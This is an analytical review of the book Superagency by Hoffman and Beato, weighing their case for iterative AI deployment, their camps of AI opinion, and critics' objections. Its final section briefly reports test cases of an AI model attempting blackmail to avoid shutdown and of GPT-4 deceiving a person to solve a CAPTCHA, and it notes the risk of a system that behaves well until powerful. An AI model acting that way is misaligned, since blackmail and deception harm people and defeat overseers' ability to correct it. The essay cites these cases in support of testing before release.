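Hoffman and Beato sort the people who argue about AI into four groups. Doomers fear that superintelligent machines with the wrong goals might destroy humanity. Gloomers think this fear distracts from nearer harms, such as job losses, disinformation and bias. Zoomers expect the benefits to far exceed the risks and want to move fast with little oversight. Hoffman and Beato count themselves among the Bloomers, who share much of that optimism but think people have to steer the technology.

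In a passage that Arango quotes, the authors write that bloomers are "not unconditionally opposed to government regulation" but believe the quickest way to make AI safer and fairer is to give many people with different values and purposes access to it.

An unsigned review of *Superagency* on the website PrometheusRoot objects that this scheme makes the authors look like the reasonable middle when they are close to the zoomers. That seems mostly right about pace, because bloomers and zoomers both want rapid release and oppose a pause. They differ over what should happen when a released product does harm, since a bloomer is then supposed to change course.

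The scheme also oversimplifies public opinion. Shortform's *PDF Summary: Superagency*, a study guide, cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey and suggests that attitudes to AI vary along several independent scales. Someone can fear both extinction and unemployment, or welcome AI in medicine but dislike it in schools.

### The reply to Orwell

*Superagency* answers fears of surveillance mainly with history. Its introduction, which the Next Big Idea Club published, says that by the mid-1960s congressional subcommittees were holding regular hearings on whether mainframe computers threatened privacy and free will. At that time only governments and large organizations could afford a computer. The book argues that personal computers, the internet and smartphones later brought "a new age of individualism and self-determination" instead of obedience.

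Beato and Hoffman add that sharing data can empower people if a system's designers aim for that. Shortform's overview of the book explains their idea of a "private commons," a privately run platform that becomes more useful as more people contribute. Shortform gives Wikipedia and LinkedIn as examples. Arango describes another of their models, GPS, which government and industry developed together and which tells people where they are without choosing where they go. Beato and Hoffman want AI to be an "informational GPS" that helps people find their way through complicated subjects.

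Hoffman and Beato also criticize George Orwell's *1984*, in which a telescreen on the wall broadcasts propaganda and watches the people in the room. According to PrometheusRoot's review, they fault Orwell for failing to imagine what people might do with a screen that works in both directions. The reviewer rightly found this criticism strained. The Party controls the telescreen, so Orwell's citizens can't use it for their own purposes, and a better design would not have changed that.

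The history is sound but incomplete. Computers did spread to individuals, but a few companies accumulated records of what those individuals did. Beato's 2013 column on Google's driverless cars shows that he knew this well. *Superagency* also warns, in Shortform's account, that authoritarian governments already use AI for surveillance and political suppression, and concludes that democracies must not fall behind. That is a reasonable argument for competing with those governments, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Orwellian fears don't come true. It suggests that the outcome depends more on who governs than on the technology.

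### Safety through use

Hoffman and Beato titled one chapter of *Superagency* (2025) "Innovation is Safety." They reject the idea that every gain in safety requires giving up some progress. They favor iterative deployment, a term they take from OpenAI, in which a developer releases a product in stages and corrects problems before releasing it more widely. Shortform gives the example of ChatGPT, whose early versions invented facts and responded badly to some requests. Millions of users exposed these faults far faster than a laboratory could have.

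Beato and his co-author, Reid Hoffman, discussed the electric car starter when talking about safety on the podcast Possible. Drivers of early gasoline cars started the engine by turning a crank at the front, which could kick back and break the driver's arm if the engine fired at the wrong moment. From 1912, Cadillac sold cars with an electric starter, which removed this danger and allowed people to drive even if they weren't strong enough to turn a crank. The safer car was also the better product, so Cadillac could improve safety and sales with the same invention.

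The example works well partly because the conditions favored a solution. A broken arm is obvious at once and has a clear cause, and the injured person was often the owner, who would gladly pay for a remedy. Pedestrians lacked that influence over what manufacturers sold, as do people harmed by someone else's AI system.

New features can also make a car more dangerous. *Move Slow and Upgrade*, by Selinger and Cahn, opens with a driver on a snowy road in a new car whose windshield suddenly fogs up. For generations, drivers could have fixed this with a familiar knob or button. The story appears under the heading "The Innovation Trap."

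PrometheusRoot considers the wider history of car safety the authors' best analogy. Better brakes, seat belts, traffic lights and driver education helped cut deaths per mile to a small fraction of their level a century ago, and nobody could have planned all of that in 1908. But governments installed the traffic lights, and from 1968 federal rules required seat belts in new American cars. This history supports learning from use, by regulators as well as others.

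In *Superagency*, Beato and Reid Hoffman want governments to measure how AI systems perform before writing new laws, and then to revise the rules as evidence comes in, much as programmers update software. They argue that strict early rules would favor large companies, which can afford to comply, and would push development toward less careful countries. They also argue that delay harms people, such as a patient whose disease AI might have helped to treat. These are serious points, though the amount of harm from delay depends on benefits that nobody can measure in advance.

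### What Beato has said on his own

According to Keen's notes for Keen On America, Beato said that individual agency is a starting point, not the goal. He compared it with the founding of the United States, when the founders cared about individual liberty as part of a larger effort to build a democracy and a republic. This emphasis is more civic than the book's talk of superpowers suggests, but it fits the definition of superagency, in which the gains belong to society. It also counts against reading the book as a case for everyone simply pleasing themselves.

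He also told Keen that technology has historically empowered individuals more than it has centralized control. He expected a future with platforms like Pol.is and Remesh rather than one like *1984*. On Pol.is, people submit short statements about a public question and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and finds the statements that win support across the groups. Taiwan used Pol.is in 2015 to look for common ground on rules for Uber. Remesh lets a moderator put questions to a large group at once, and participants answer in their own words and rate one another's answers.

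These examples fit because they use software to gather opinions that a normal public meeting would miss. A shy person can vote on a statement without standing up to defend it. But the organizers still choose the question, and the government can ignore the result. Such platforms make it easier for officials to listen, which is a smaller change than a transfer of power. Keen commented, "I hope he's right."

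Beato was less sure about the big technology companies, and it was on this subject that Keen noticed the most distance between him and Hoffman. Beato and Keen also discussed how to make AI benefit society broadly, not just Silicon Valley's billionaires. The episode notes don't include Beato's conclusions. Hoffman has since qualified his optimism a little. Notes to a later episode of Keen On America summarize his essay "Faith in the Possible" as arguing that technology's arc bends toward access, "but not on its own."

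The closest thing to a statement by Beato alone on catastrophic risk is his interviewer Keen's remark that Beato thinks the doomers and gloomers "have it all wrong." Keen's summary is casual and gives no reasons. The more careful introduction to *Superagency* acknowledges that even some AI developers believe superintelligent systems could threaten humanity with extinction, and that people with bad intentions could use AI to do catastrophic damage before such systems exist. Beato's known views on regulating AI are those he shares with Hoffman.

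### Objections and replies

Hoffman's investments are the most obvious reason for suspicion. He grants in the introduction that critics may see his optimism as self-serving hype. He replies that he invests in AI because he believes it can do great good, and that his work has let him see its progress firsthand. Goldman also reports that, according to a spokesperson, Hoffman's charitable foundation holds his shares in OpenAI's for-profit arm, so any gains will support his philanthropy.

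PrometheusRoot points out that a biased person would give the same defense. Hoffman may well be sincere, but sincere investors can still misjudge evidence about their own industry, and the foundation's shares are only part of his interest in AI. This is a reason to check the book's examples and look for ones it leaves out, but it doesn't show that the book's arguments are wrong. The defense is Hoffman's alone, since he wrote that part of the introduction in the first person.

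Kirkus Reviews called *Superagency* "largely sophomoric" and objected to a passage that compares regulating AI with outlawing robbery. Hoffman and Beato had written that laws against robbery reduce the chance of a mugging but can't guarantee safety. The reviewer thought the two fields too different to compare. The comparison is fair in that no rule brings certainty, but it does little to support Hoffman and Beato's case, because people still want laws against robbery.

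Kirkus also suspected that chatbots had reinforced the authors' biases, because Beato mentions "endless conversations" with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini while drafting. This is speculation. Hoffman had already made much of the argument in *Impromptu*, and Beato was using history to respond to scares long before these chatbots existed.

A better objection to the car analogy is that a car doesn't choose where to go. *Is AI expanding human agency or outsourcing it?*, an unsigned review on the human-resources site People Matters, asks whether people who hand their thinking to AI gain agency or only convenience. Hoffman and Beato acknowledge that AI might become able to replace people entirely. Unlike those who want to slow AI down, they argue that if it may take decisions away from people, people need to get involved in shaping it now. Hoffman told Goldman that new technologies have always taken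 away some kinds of agency while adding others. The car, for example, made it harder to ride a horse down the street but let people travel farther. He also expected the transition to AI to be painful.

That reply works for a tool that its user directs, but it is less convincing for a system that makes the choices. A closer comparison for such a system may be the driverless car, which Beato once feared would leave people with no say over whether to drive.

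The hardest objection to developing AI by trial and error is that some mistakes can't be undone. People Matters argues that the stakes may be too high for this approach. It cites Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT and whose case is among the legal challenges to OpenAI. Any later change to the product comes too late for his family. On a larger scale, the journalist Robert Wright warns in *The God Test* that today's decisions about AI could lead to "irreversible dystopia." Publishers Weekly found the book intriguing but unconvincing.

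According to Shortform, Hoffman and Beato want developers to start with small groups of users, keep humans in charge and be ready to withdraw a system that causes problems. This should catch faults that appear early and on a small scale, but it offers little protection against a system that behaves well until it is powerful, or against one that anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies.

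Beato and his co-author also argue that nobody could enforce a ban. Coordinating the world's governments, they write, would be like herding cats, "if cats were armed, tribal," and had different gods. They conclude that the surest protection against a bad future is to build a better one first. A ban would be hard to enforce, but that doesn't make rapid release safe, and some people think governments could do more. On a 2026 podcast from Lawfare, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo discussed "AI 2040," a plan to delay superintelligence in which the United States and China would be extremely open with each other about their research. Nobody has tried the plan, so it can't refute Beato and his co-author, but they would have to show that this kind of agreement is impossible.

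### Evidence from use and from testing

Events have supported *Superagency*'s argument about access. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, which is close to the mass adoption that the book's definition of superagency requires. That figure doesn't measure how much those people gained, or whether anyone else benefited.

The evidence on learning from use is mixed. Shortform notes that feedback from ChatGPT's users shaped later improvements, but some of the most alarming AI behavior was found in tests rather than through public use. Publishers Weekly mentions two of Wright's examples. Anthropic's Claude attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down, and OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended not to be a robot to get human help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. These cases support thorough testing before release, whether or not the product is released in stages.
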